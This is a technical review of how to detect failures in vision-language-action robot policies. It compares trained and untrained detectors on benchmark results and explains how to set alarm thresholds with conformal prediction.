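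Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, the expected share of the task remaining is 0.5. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is the difference, 0.3. If the robot stays stuck at that point, the score rises to 0.8 at 20 seconds, when the expected share remaining is 0.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on π0.5 with six simulated tasks, using 300 demonstrations. It added 0.026 ms per step, compared with 550 ms for Robometer. The table shows AUROC for whole rollouts and for single moments, where every moment after a hand-marked point of failure counts as failed. SAFE, which learns to predict failure directly from the activations, and the fine-tuned Robometer were both trained on failed rollouts.

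| Detector | Failed rollouts in training | Whole rollouts | Single moments | Whole rollouts, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| logpZO (novelty of the activations) | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | Not tested |

The result on unseen tasks is the most impressive. The probe works almost as well on them as on seen tasks, while novelty detection loses most of its value, presumably because everything about a new task is novel. But a new task still needs an expected duration.

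The probe is less convincing as an early warning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Its score also includes elapsed time. In the example above, a robot that finishes after 30 seconds scores 0.5 at that moment even if the probe correctly reads 0, so a slow success can set off an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the probe with a baseline that uses only elapsed time, so it isn't clear how much of the AUROC comes from elapsed time alone.

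The activations do seem to contribute. The same formula with a probe on PaliGemma, the VLM π0.5 was built from, gave an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.93 for π0.5 in that comparison. With a probe on the untuned Robometer, it gave 0.61. The clock term works the same way in all three, so the quality of the progress estimate must matter.

On a physical arm, with 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, the probe has a reported overall AUROC of 0.78 for single moments, the highest of the methods tested. But the plain average of the six tasks' values is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so the probe's lead depends on how one combines the tasks. The probe scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills happen partly by chance and take up little of the image, so the activations may barely change. But the probe's score on that task rose to 0.84 when they left the task out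 of the training data, which suggests that results for single tasks are unstable with so few rollouts.

A probe may also miss failures in which the VLA misinterprets the instruction, because the VLA's activations can indicate normal progress towards the wrong goal. A separate VLM interprets the instruction independently, and VLM judges are fairly good at detecting when a policy has chosen the wrong object. Guardian detected 85% of these failures.

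## Training a detector on labelled failures

The progress probe is trained only on successful rollouts. A builder who also has failed rollouts can train a network on the same activations to distinguish success from failure. Collecting failures takes robot time, someone has to label how each attempt ended, and retraining the policy may make the old recordings useless. Whether failures are worth collecting depends on how much they improve the detector, especially on tasks for which it has no examples.

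### Learning from outcomes alone

*SAFE* starts from the observation that when the VLA π0-FAST fails on LIBERO-10, its embeddings for different tasks fall in the same region of a two-dimensional map. In one rollout, the embeddings enter that region only after the robot drops a pot. If failures produce similar activations across tasks, a detector trained on some tasks can recognise failures on others. The pattern is weaker for OpenVLA, whose failures form many small clusters, and for π0-FAST on a physical arm, where the map shows no clear separation.

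SAFE takes the embedding e_t from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA converts it into action tokens or a flow velocity, and feeds it to a small network that outputs a score. As with ActProbe, the only label is the rollout's outcome y, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

The accumulating version, SAFE-MLP, applies a network g to each embedding separately and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

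The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1, so the score grows by at most 1 per step. The loss for one rollout is

L = y Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y) Σ_t s_t

which pulls the score towards t in failures and towards 0 in successes. If the network outputs 0.8 at every step of a failing rollout and 0.1 at every step of a healthy one, the scores after 50 steps are 40 and 5. Early outputs carry the most weight, because each one stays in all the later sums. In a 100-step rollout the first output enters 100 sums and the last enters one.

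The recurrent version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which can fall again if the robot recovers. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy, applied at every step:

L = −Σ_t [y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

Both networks have one or two layers, train in under a minute and add less than 1 ms per step. They also need fairly little data. On LIBERO-10, SAFE trained on 210 rollouts, 60% of those from seven tasks. Judging by the policies' success rates, about 100 of the 210 were failures for OpenVLA and about 30 for π0.

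### SAFE on unseen tasks

The unseen tasks were the other three in LIBERO-10 and one in four of those in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark modelled on real robot recordings. The table shows AUROC averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark. The score comparing overlapping plans is averaged over only three because it doesn't apply to OpenVLA.

| Score | Fitted on failures | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
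|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cosine distance to nearest neighbours | Yes | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement between single overlapping plans | No | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | Yes | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | No | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The novelty scores in this comparison also used data from failures, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.74 or 0.71 doesn't measure the value of having that data. The nearest-neighbour score, for example, is the distance to embeddings from successes minus the distance to embeddings from failures, and logpZO used one network for each outcome. *SAFE* doesn't test these scores in their original form, fitted on successes alone.

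Only the two action-based scores used no failures at all. On the three combinations where both apply, SAFE-MLP averaged an AUROC of 0.80 and the plan-overlap score averaged 0.74. Across all four combinations, SAFE-MLP scored seven points higher than the variance of sampled actions. Training on failures therefore added roughly six or seven points of AUROC over simple action scores, which is useful but not decisive.

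SAFE-MLP's lead over nearest neighbours is also fragile. It was ahead by 13.5 points on SimplerEnv, but by an average of less than one point on the three LIBERO combinations. Across the three random task splits, its AUROC on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. For a builder with failed rollouts, the nearest-neighbour score is therefore the better one to try first, since it needs no training.

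### Detectors trained on successes alone

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison of detectors trained on both successes and failures with novelty detectors trained only on successes. Its detector, also called Foresight, needs no access to the policy's internals. A world model takes recent camera frames and the policy's proposed action chunk, and predicts the embedding of the scene that those actions should produce. A second network, trained on rollout outcomes as in SAFE, reads the sequence of predictions and outputs a failure score at each step. Including the actions helps to resolve ambiguous images. For example, a cup on the table is normal before a grasp, but after a command to lift, it shows that the grasp has failed.

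The table gives AUROC and the average length of a successful rollout on three simulated benchmarks. Gauge is a novelty detector that also uses a world model's embeddings.

| Detector | Trained on failures | LIBERO-10 (253 steps) | ManiSkill-Long (1,484 steps) | BEHAVIOR-1K (8,557 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| RND | No | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gauge | No | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
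| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Foresight | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Training on labelled failures made almost no difference on the two shorter benchmarks, but it helped on BEHAVIOR-1K, where a robot moves around a house for thousands of steps. Perhaps successful rollouts of that length vary so much that novelty is a poor sign of failure. However, Zhang and colleagues divided the rollouts at random, so every test task also appeared in training. This split favours novelty scores, which are least reliable on new tasks.

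SAFE-MLP scored only 0.52 on LIBERO-10 in these tests, although *SAFE* reports 0.90 for the same policy on seen tasks. The method is evidently sensitive to implementation, so comparisons that show another method beating SAFE warrant some caution.

Foresight can monitor a policy other than the one it was trained on, but not reliably. A detector trained on rollouts from π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.94 on rollouts from ACT, a smaller policy, but one trained on ACT rollouts reached only 0.56 on π0.5 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes that would end an attempt by ACT, such as missing the first of two objects. Running the world model also takes a lot of computation, which may make Foresight too slow for fast tasks.

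### Which part of a failed rollout to learn from

Suppose a robot works well for 200 steps, drops the object, and runs until step 300. SAFE labels all 300 steps as failure, so the detector is trained to classify the 200 good steps as failure too. Three papers from 2026 deal with this in different ways.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, let the network find the telling moments. They use two losses, here written for a failed rollout F and a successful rollout S:

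L_inter = max(0, m_r − max_t s_t(F) + max_t s_t(S))

L_intra = max(0, m_o − average score from the onset on + average score before it)

The first loss requires only that the highest score in the failed rollout exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin m_r, regardless of when the peak occurs. The second loss takes the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score as the onset of failure and widens the gap between the scores before and after it.

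For example, suppose the failed rollout's scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the successful rollout's scores peak at 0.3. With a margin of 1, the first loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training keeps pushing the two peaks apart. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the fourth step. They average 0.13 before that step and 0.85 from it onward. The difference, 0.72, exceeds a margin of 0.5, so the second loss is 0.

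On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, this raised balanced accuracy from SAFE-MLP's 0.78 to 0.83 with OpenVLA and from 0.80 to 0.89 with π0. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, it reached 0.71 with π0.5, against 0.64 for SAFE-MLP, but the nearest-neighbour score, again with access to failures, came close at 0.70.

Park and colleagues also trained their network with the failure label on every step, and balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points. That drop probably overstates the harm of uniform labels, because SAFE-MLP also uses them and trailed the full method by only 4 or 5 points on the same data.

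In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the VLM Gemini to find the time of failure in the recordings, at a cost of about one cent per failed episode. When they train their detector, VLA-TuG, they discard the part of each failed rollout from that time on. They argue that later embeddings teach a network to recognize attempts that have already failed, when it should learn to recognize attempts that are about to fail. Park and colleagues do nearly the opposite, with a second loss that lowers scores before the onset of failure. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the detector is meant to predict failures or confirm them.

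To measure how well a detector predicts failures, Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They average this early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of rollouts would score 20%. The table shows results on unseen tasks in simulation. GR00T is another VLA, and the LIBERO-X tests also use it.

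| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 48% | 35% | 40% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47% | 51% | 39% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47% | 41% | 46% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39% | 30% | 24% |

VLA-TuG clearly leads in two of the five tests, including the one with entirely new skills. Early warning on new tasks remains hard for every method, and on a physical robot all three scored within about six points of random guessing.

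Labelled failures are also needed to estimate how many failures a detector will miss, since successes alone only let a builder limit false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate their threshold on both successes and failures so that it bounds both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. When the detector can't meet the requested rates, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target.

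### Passing the outcome back one step at a time

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a network f to output the probability that the rollout will succeed. Only the last step learns from the outcome. Every earlier step learns from the prediction one step later:

L = Σ_{t<T} (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

Here y is 1 for success, h_t is the information available up to step t, and f⁻ is a slightly older copy of the network, used to keep training stable. Reinforcement learning uses the same rule, called temporal-difference learning, to estimate how much reward a situation will lead to.

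Suppose situation B occurs in ten rollouts, eight of them successful, and situation A occurs once, just before B, in a rollout that fails. Training on outcomes pushes the predicted chance of success from A towards 0. Temporal-difference training pushes it towards 0.8, because A led to B, which usually ends in success, and the one failure may have been bad luck after B.

With SAFE's recurrent network, the new loss made the predicted probabilities more accurate on unseen tasks in five of six tests, as measured by the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With π0 on LIBERO-10, the score fell from 0.172 to 0.097.

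The ranking of failures above successes improved less consistently. In the same π0 test, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.83, but it fell by up to 0.04 in three of the other five tests. With the non-recurrent network, the temporal-difference loss gave a lower AUROC than cross-entropy in all six tests. The temporal-difference loss is therefore worth trying with a recurrent network when the builder needs a meaningful probability, but not as a general replacement for cross-entropy.

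Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also show that training on labelled outcomes can make a weak signal useful. Simple averages of OpenVLA's token probabilities detected failures no better than chance on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. A recurrent network trained on the same probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for SAFE, which uses the hidden states. Cross-entropy did almost as well as the temporal-difference loss on these tasks, so the labels evidently mattered more than the choice of loss.

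### Rerunning the policy under altered conditions

A detector trained on failures in tidy scenes may not recognise failures caused by clutter or a reworded instruction. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) produce such failures by rerunning the policy in simulation after paraphrasing the instruction or adding distracting objects that don't block the robot's path. Each new rollout has its own actions, embeddings and outcome. They add these rollouts to the data used to train SAFE's network and set its threshold.

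The tests used stronger changes, including new objects and different lighting. The table shows F1 averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 combines the precision of the alarms with the detection rate.

| Detector | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, physical arm | π0-FAST, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

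SAFECAST beat SAFE every time. But in the last row, with π0 on the physical arm, calling every rollout a failure gave a much better F1 than either detector. That strategy gets a high F1 whenever most rollouts fail, so F1 isn't a good measure for this comparison.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report larger gains in AUROC, such as from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation. But they compute AUROC from the error rates at the nine threshold settings rather than from the scores. Changing the calibration data alone can therefore raise it, so their figures aren't comparable with the other AUROCs here. The results support rerunning the policy in altered scenes for anyone who already plans to train SAFE, but they don't show that the resulting detector is good enough to rely on.

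### Explaining the alarm

An operator can't tell from a single score what is going wrong. VLA-TuG has a second output that assigns the failure to one of ten types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. On unseen simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher, in relative terms, than always guessing the most common type. If all ten types occur in the test, always guessing one type scores 10%, so the best result is only about 18%.

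Other researchers look for the explanation inside the policy. Each number in a VLA's activation x mixes many quantities, so no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of learned directions u_i, with strengths α_i that are nearly all zero:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + … + α_m u_m

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the directions, so each direction, or feature, tends to stand for one thing. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) match features to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". They accept a match only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active in new rollouts.

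Their monitor, MIND, computes its score as a weighted sum of the named features' recent activity, so we can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to an alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early. A person watching the gripper close short of the bowl couldn't tell whether the policy had closed it too early or misjudged the position.

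MIND lost little accuracy by using only named features. With π0.5 in simulation, it had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successes, compared with 0.988 and 6% for a monitor that used the full activation. Its explanations were much less reliable. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and about a third of cases with π0.5, roughly as often as a fixed rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts.

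Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, also found that sparse features preserve the information about failure. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, the sparse features predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations. Of the 30 rollouts that activated one particular feature most strongly, 29 failed, typically with the robot hovering almost motionless beside its target.

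Rogers and colleagues restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate the point after which the policy almost never recovered. Before that point, the detector's AUROC was 0.71. A threshold that caught 55% of failures in time also raised an alarm in 25% of successful runs.

### Are failures too varied to collect?

The main argument against these detectors is that no set of labelled failures includes every way a robot can fail. In a cup-stacking test by Ahmed and colleagues, the best monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. The test was small, and the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little failure to learn from. But the larger tests show the same weakness. On LIBERO-X, for example,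 SAFE-LSTM's early detection rate fell from 63% on seen tasks to 30% on new skills.

Defenders of labelled failures reply that novelty detection, the usual alternative, does worse on new tasks, and the evidence supports them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested unseen tasks, the novelty detector logpZO lost most of its ability to detect failures, while SAFE, which trains on labelled failures, lost little. In Park and colleagues' tests, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance dropped to 0.51 on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, even though the method had failures to compare with.

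This reply is a good reason to avoid novelty scores on a robot that often gets new tasks, but it doesn't show that collecting failures is necessary. The progress probe, which needs no failure data, matched SAFE on Bhardwaj and colleagues' unseen tasks. The plan-overlap score in SAFE's comparison did equally well on seen and unseen tasks because it wasn't trained on either. A detector trained on failures has to outperform these scores by enough to justify collecting the failures, and so far its advantage is modest.

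The better the policy, the harder it is to collect enough failures to train a detector. A team that runs 200 trials to measure a policy's success rate also collects 80 labelled failures if the policy succeeds 60% of the time, but only 4 if it succeeds 98% of the time. *SAFE* left out one simulated task for this reason.

### Choosing a detector for the failures available

Without labelled failures, a detector can use a score based on plan consistency, uncertainty, novelty or progress. A handful of labelled failures is probably best used to test those scores and pick one, because a network trained on ten failures may learn little beyond those ten.

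A few dozen failures may not be enough to train a detector that beats simple scores. With π0 on LIBERO-10, the two versions of SAFE trained on about 30 failures and reached 0.73 and 0.71 on unseen tasks, while the variance of ten sampled actions reached 0.75 without training. With OpenVLA and about 100 failures, SAFE reached 0.73 and the variance 0.65. The policies also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of failures. Still, it suggests that a trained detector is worth keeping only if it beats the simple scores on tasks left out of its training.

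With a hundred or more failures spread over several tasks, a small recurrent network is a sensible default, and the losses of Park and colleagues are the first refinement to try because they need no extra labels. If the alarm has to come before the damage, it is worth using a VLM to label when each failure happens. If the policy's internals are hidden, the detector can use the policy's token probabilities, where available, or a world model like Foresight's. A team that expects cluttered scenes or reworded instructions should use some of its robot time to run the policy under those conditions, since repeating the same tidy scene mostly produces the kinds of failure it already has.

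## Setting the alarm threshold from successful runs

The alarm threshold usually comes from successful rollouts, even for a detector trained on failures. Builders first choose how to combine the scores within a rollout. They then collect successful rollouts that were not used to train the detector and record one number for each, normally its highest combined score. Finally, they pick a threshold that a new successful rollout will rarely cross.

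Conformal prediction provides the rule for the last step. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades. It assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, so it works for entropies, distances and network outputs.

### Combining scores within a rollout

These invented scores show how the threshold depends on whether a detector uses single scores, a three-step window or a running sum.

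| Rollout | Scores | Highest single score | Highest window sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one spike | 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1 | 9 | 11 | 14 at the end |
| Slow success | 1 at each of 30 steps | 1 | 3 | 30 at the end |
| Failure | 4 at every step | 4 | 12 | Passes 30 at step 8 |

A threshold on single scores has to be at least 9 to avoid a false alarm on the spike, and at that level it misses the failure. With a threshold of 11, the window detects the failure at step 3. The running sum detects it only at step 8, because its threshold has to allow for the slow success.

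Römer and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested FIPER, which combines action entropy (ACE) with a novelty score (RND). STAC was more accurate with a running sum than with a window, but it raised alarms much later. Using single scores caused false alarms in most successful rollouts and was only slightly faster than using a window.

The best window length varied from 1 step for RND to 45 steps for ACE. Römer and colleagues picked these lengths using their test results, which include failures. A team that has only successful runs can't do that, so it has to estimate from the task how long a harmless hesitation lasts.

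### The conformal threshold

Suppose we have M successful rollouts, each reduced to its highest combined score. If a new success comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the joint ranking. For a target false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with

k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new success exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top M + 1 − k places, which has a probability of at most δ.

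With 50 successful rollouts and a 5% target false-alarm rate, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. A new success exceeds it with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. The ordinary 95th percentile would be the 48th smallest score, which a new success exceeds with probability 3/51, or 5.9%, slightly above the 5% target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, uses an uncorrected percentile of this kind and therefore describes its error rate as approximate.

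With 10 successful rollouts, 11 × 0.95 is 10.45, which rounds up to 11, so the rule would set the threshold at the 11th smallest score. There are only 10 scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The best available choice is the highest of the 10 scores, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/11.

| Successful rollouts | Lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed |
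|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 99 | 1% |

Several tests on physical robots set the threshold from only 10 successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%. Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold for the chair-pushing robot at the 95th percentile of 10 scores. Römer and colleagues used 10 rollouts for each of their two physical tasks and averaged their results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%, of which only the 10% target is attainable with so few rollouts.

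Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used 19 successful runs for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, so their threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. With the wrist camera, their main model raised alarms in 2.5% of new successful runs, and the average over four training runs was 4.7%. They trained the detector on human demonstrations and calibrated it on separate policy rollouts.

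### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that scores each rollout at random also satisfies it, but with a 5% false-alarm target it would catch only about 5% of failures.

The guarantee also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct, which depends on how often the robot fails and how many of its failures the detector catches, as well as on the false-alarm rate. *SAFE* nonetheless states that a score above a threshold with target α indicates a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α".

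The bound also applies only to the average over all the calibration sets a team might collect. With the highest of 19 scores as the threshold, the average false-alarm rate is 5%, but the rate for a particular set can be higher. It exceeds 5% whenever all 19 calibration scores fall within the lowest 95% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance that it exceeds 10% is 14%. With 50 rollouts and the 49th smallest score as the threshold, the chance of exceeding 5% is 28% and the chance of exceeding 10% is 3%.

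Agia and colleagues found a similar spread when they calibrated twelve scores for the box-closing task, each on 50 successful runs with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On familiar boxes, the actual rates ranged from 2% to 10% and averaged 5.5%.

A team that wants more certainty can collect more successful runs. Setting the threshold at the highest of 45 scores gives a 90% chance that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. Podolinsky and colleagues use labelled failures to calibrate two bounds with this stronger kind of guarantee. On familiar tasks, both bounds held in every run where their procedure returned a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other methods. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that the procedure can return no threshold.

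Finally, the bound on false alarms holds only on average across situations. Suppose 80% of rollouts start from an easy position, where the false-alarm rate is 1%, and 20% start from a hard one, where it is 21%. The overall rate is 5%, which meets the bound, but an operator who mostly sees hard starts would find the detector unreliable. *A Gentle Introduction* notes that for arbitrary continuous distributions, no method can guarantee the rate for each case. A team can still calibrate separately for a few known groups if it has enough successes in each. Römer and colleagues set one threshold per task for their ensemble score, VFD. Doing this for ten tasks with a 5% target takes at least 190 successes, or 19 per task.

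### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Scores often depend on the stage of the task. If successful runs typically score 5 during a grasp and 2 while carrying the object, a constant threshold has to be above 5, so a score of 4 while carrying raises no alarm. A time-varying threshold could be 6 during the grasp and 3 afterwards.

Xu and colleagues build such a threshold, called a conformal band, from two separate groups of successes. The first group gives the mean score μ_t at each step t and a scale σ_t, which can be constant or larger at steps where successes vary more. Each rollout j in the second group is then reduced to its largest scaled deviation above the mean:

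D_j = max over t of (s_{j,t} − μ_t) / σ_t

The band's width h is a high quantile of these deviations, and the alarm threshold at step t is μ_t + hσ_t. Because each rollout still contributes only one number, the ranking argument applies to the whole rollout.

Setting the threshold separately at each step, at the 95th percentile of the successes' scores, does not limit the false-alarm rate for a whole run to 5%. A successful run has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 planning steps would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, which lowers this figure, but not necessarily to 5%.

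Splitting the successes raises the lowest false-alarm rate a team can guarantee, because only the second group determines the width. If a team divides 10 rollouts equally, that minimum is 1/6, or 17%. For a towel-folding robot, Xu and colleagues used 7 successes for the mean and 23 for the width, which is just enough for a 5% target.

A band can raise alarms much earlier than a constant threshold. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band in eight simulated settings, the average detection time fell in all of them. On a task of placing a square nut on a peg, it fell from step 352 to step 119, while successful rollouts took 151 steps on average. The constant threshold is slow here because STAC's score is a running sum, so the threshold has to exceed totals that successful rollouts reach only at the end. Accuracy weighted by the policy's success rate rose in five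 settings and fell in three.

Bands work best when successful runs follow a similar schedule. If the robot needs a second attempt to grasp an object, every later step is delayed, and normal scores may be compared with those from the wrong stage of the task. Römer and colleagues recommend a constant threshold when the data include several ways of completing the task that differ in timing. A band also needs enough successful runs at every time step, which is a problem near the end if most runs have already finished.

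### Joining two detectors

Suppose two detectors have false-alarm rates of at most δ₁ and δ₂. If an alarm from either is enough (OR), the combined bound is δ₁ + δ₂, because in the worst case they raise false alarms in different rollouts. If both must raise an alarm (AND), the combined bound is the smaller of δ₁ and δ₂, because every combined false alarm is also a false alarm from each detector. With two bounds of 5%, OR gives 10% and AND gives 5%.

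The surgical detector monitors two cameras, and either can trigger an alarm. Each camera's false-alarm rate is bounded at 5%, so the combined rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%. Calibrating each camera at 2.5% would restore the overall 5% bound but would require at least 39 successful runs instead of 19.

Calibrating the combined alarm directly takes fewer successful runs than calibrating each score separately. A team can divide each score by a typical value from other data, then treat the larger result at each step as a single score if either one should trigger the alarm (OR), or the smaller result if both must be high (AND). The thresholds can then be lower than with separate calibration, so the pair should catch more failures with the same bound on false alarms.

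Sentinel also uses OR, but its VLM judge has no bound, so Agia claims none for the combination.

Römer and colleagues tested both rules for FIPER's two scores with three kinds of threshold. The step-by-step threshold handles each time step separately. The table gives averages over five tasks and over targets from 1% to 10%.

| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time, share of limit |
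|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 47% |
| AND | Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 45% |
| AND | Step-by-step | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |
| OR | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 8% |
| OR | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 20% |
| OR | Step-by-step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 2% |

With the AND rule, the conformal band and the step-by-step threshold are equally accurate, so the choice depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with late or missed detections. FIPER's main results use the step-by-step threshold, so the guarantee that Römer and colleagues prove for the two conformal thresholds does not apply to them.

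The conformal thresholds also missed their target false-alarm rates, which averaged 5.5% per score. At those rates, the OR rule should have raised false alarms in at most 11% of successful runs on average. With the band, it raised them in 82%, so at least one of the two scores alone must have raised alarms in 41% or more of the successful runs.

### Why false alarms exceed the target

The main reason in FIPER's case is probably that the test successes didn't resemble the calibration ones. All calibration rollouts came from familiar conditions, while 70% of the simulated test rollouts and all of the physical ones had altered objects or starting positions. These changes break exchangeability, the conformal prediction requirement that shuffling the calibration and test rollouts together wouldn't change their statistics.

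In the box-closing task, the twelve thresholds that had averaged a 5.5% false-alarm rate gave rates from 0% to 100% on unfamiliar boxes. A score may keep its false-alarm rate under a shift, as STAC with MMD did, but this can't be predicted from the calibration.

On physical robots, Xu and colleagues found that some scores calibrated only in familiar conditions raised an alarm in every rollout once the conditions changed. Calibrating thresholds on successes from the changed conditions usually worked better, but such successes are harder to collect when the policy often fails there. For a robot cleaning up a spill with an unfamiliar towel, they had only 10 successes to set the band's width. SAFECAST similarly calibrates on altered scenes, but this covers only the kinds of change that the team thought to include.

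Training a detector and setting its threshold on the same runs can also raise the false-alarm rate. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so its scores on those runs are too low, and so is the threshold set from them. Römer and colleagues used the same successful runs to train RND's predictor network and to set its threshold. They report that this worked well in practice, but suggest that separate and larger datasets might bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target.

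Zhang and colleagues compute both the mean and the width of Foresight's band from the same rollouts. Each rollout shifts the mean towards itself, so its deviation looks too small. With 10 independent rollouts, a new successful rollout typically deviates from the mean by about 11% more than the calibration rollouts do. With 50, the difference is only 2%, so this reuse matters mainly for small calibration sets.

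New tasks also cause problems for detectors that monitor VLAs. *SAFE* sets its band using successes on seen tasks and applies it to unseen ones. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of five test sets and exceeded it on the other three. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this practice lacks a guarantee, but argue that the thresholds transfer well because successes produce similar scores on seen and unseen tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On unseen tasks, the methods they compared against met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs. Their own method has a stronger guarantee on familiar tasks, but the guarantee often did not hold on unseen ones, where the method met the target in 40% to 86% of the runs that returned a threshold.

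A threshold can also become outdated on a robot that keeps doing the same job. Ward and colleagues warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour shift the data. They add that recordings from a working robot are correlated over time. Reducing each rollout to one number deals with the correlation within a rollout but not between rollouts. Fifty successes recorded in one afternoon share the same lighting and camera position, so they contain less information than fifty collected over several weeks.

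A team can check a threshold by counting alarms in recent successful runs that it didn't use for calibration. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 20 independent successful runs would occur only about 8% of the time. A count that high is a good reason to collect new calibration rollouts.

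## Testing a detector without rewarding it for elapsed time

The usual scoring rule, which Agia also uses, counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as a detection. Failed rollouts often run to the time limit, while successful ones stop as soon as the robot finishes, so the detector has more time to raise an alarm in failures. Any score that grows with time can then separate failures from successes, even if it contains no information about the robot.

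The LIBERO simulator stops rollouts in this way, and *SAFE* warns that a detector that only counted steps would look perfect there. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *EgoOddball*, using SAFE's own LIBERO rollouts of π0-FAST. Every failure ran to the limit of 104 planning steps and no success did, so the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.0.

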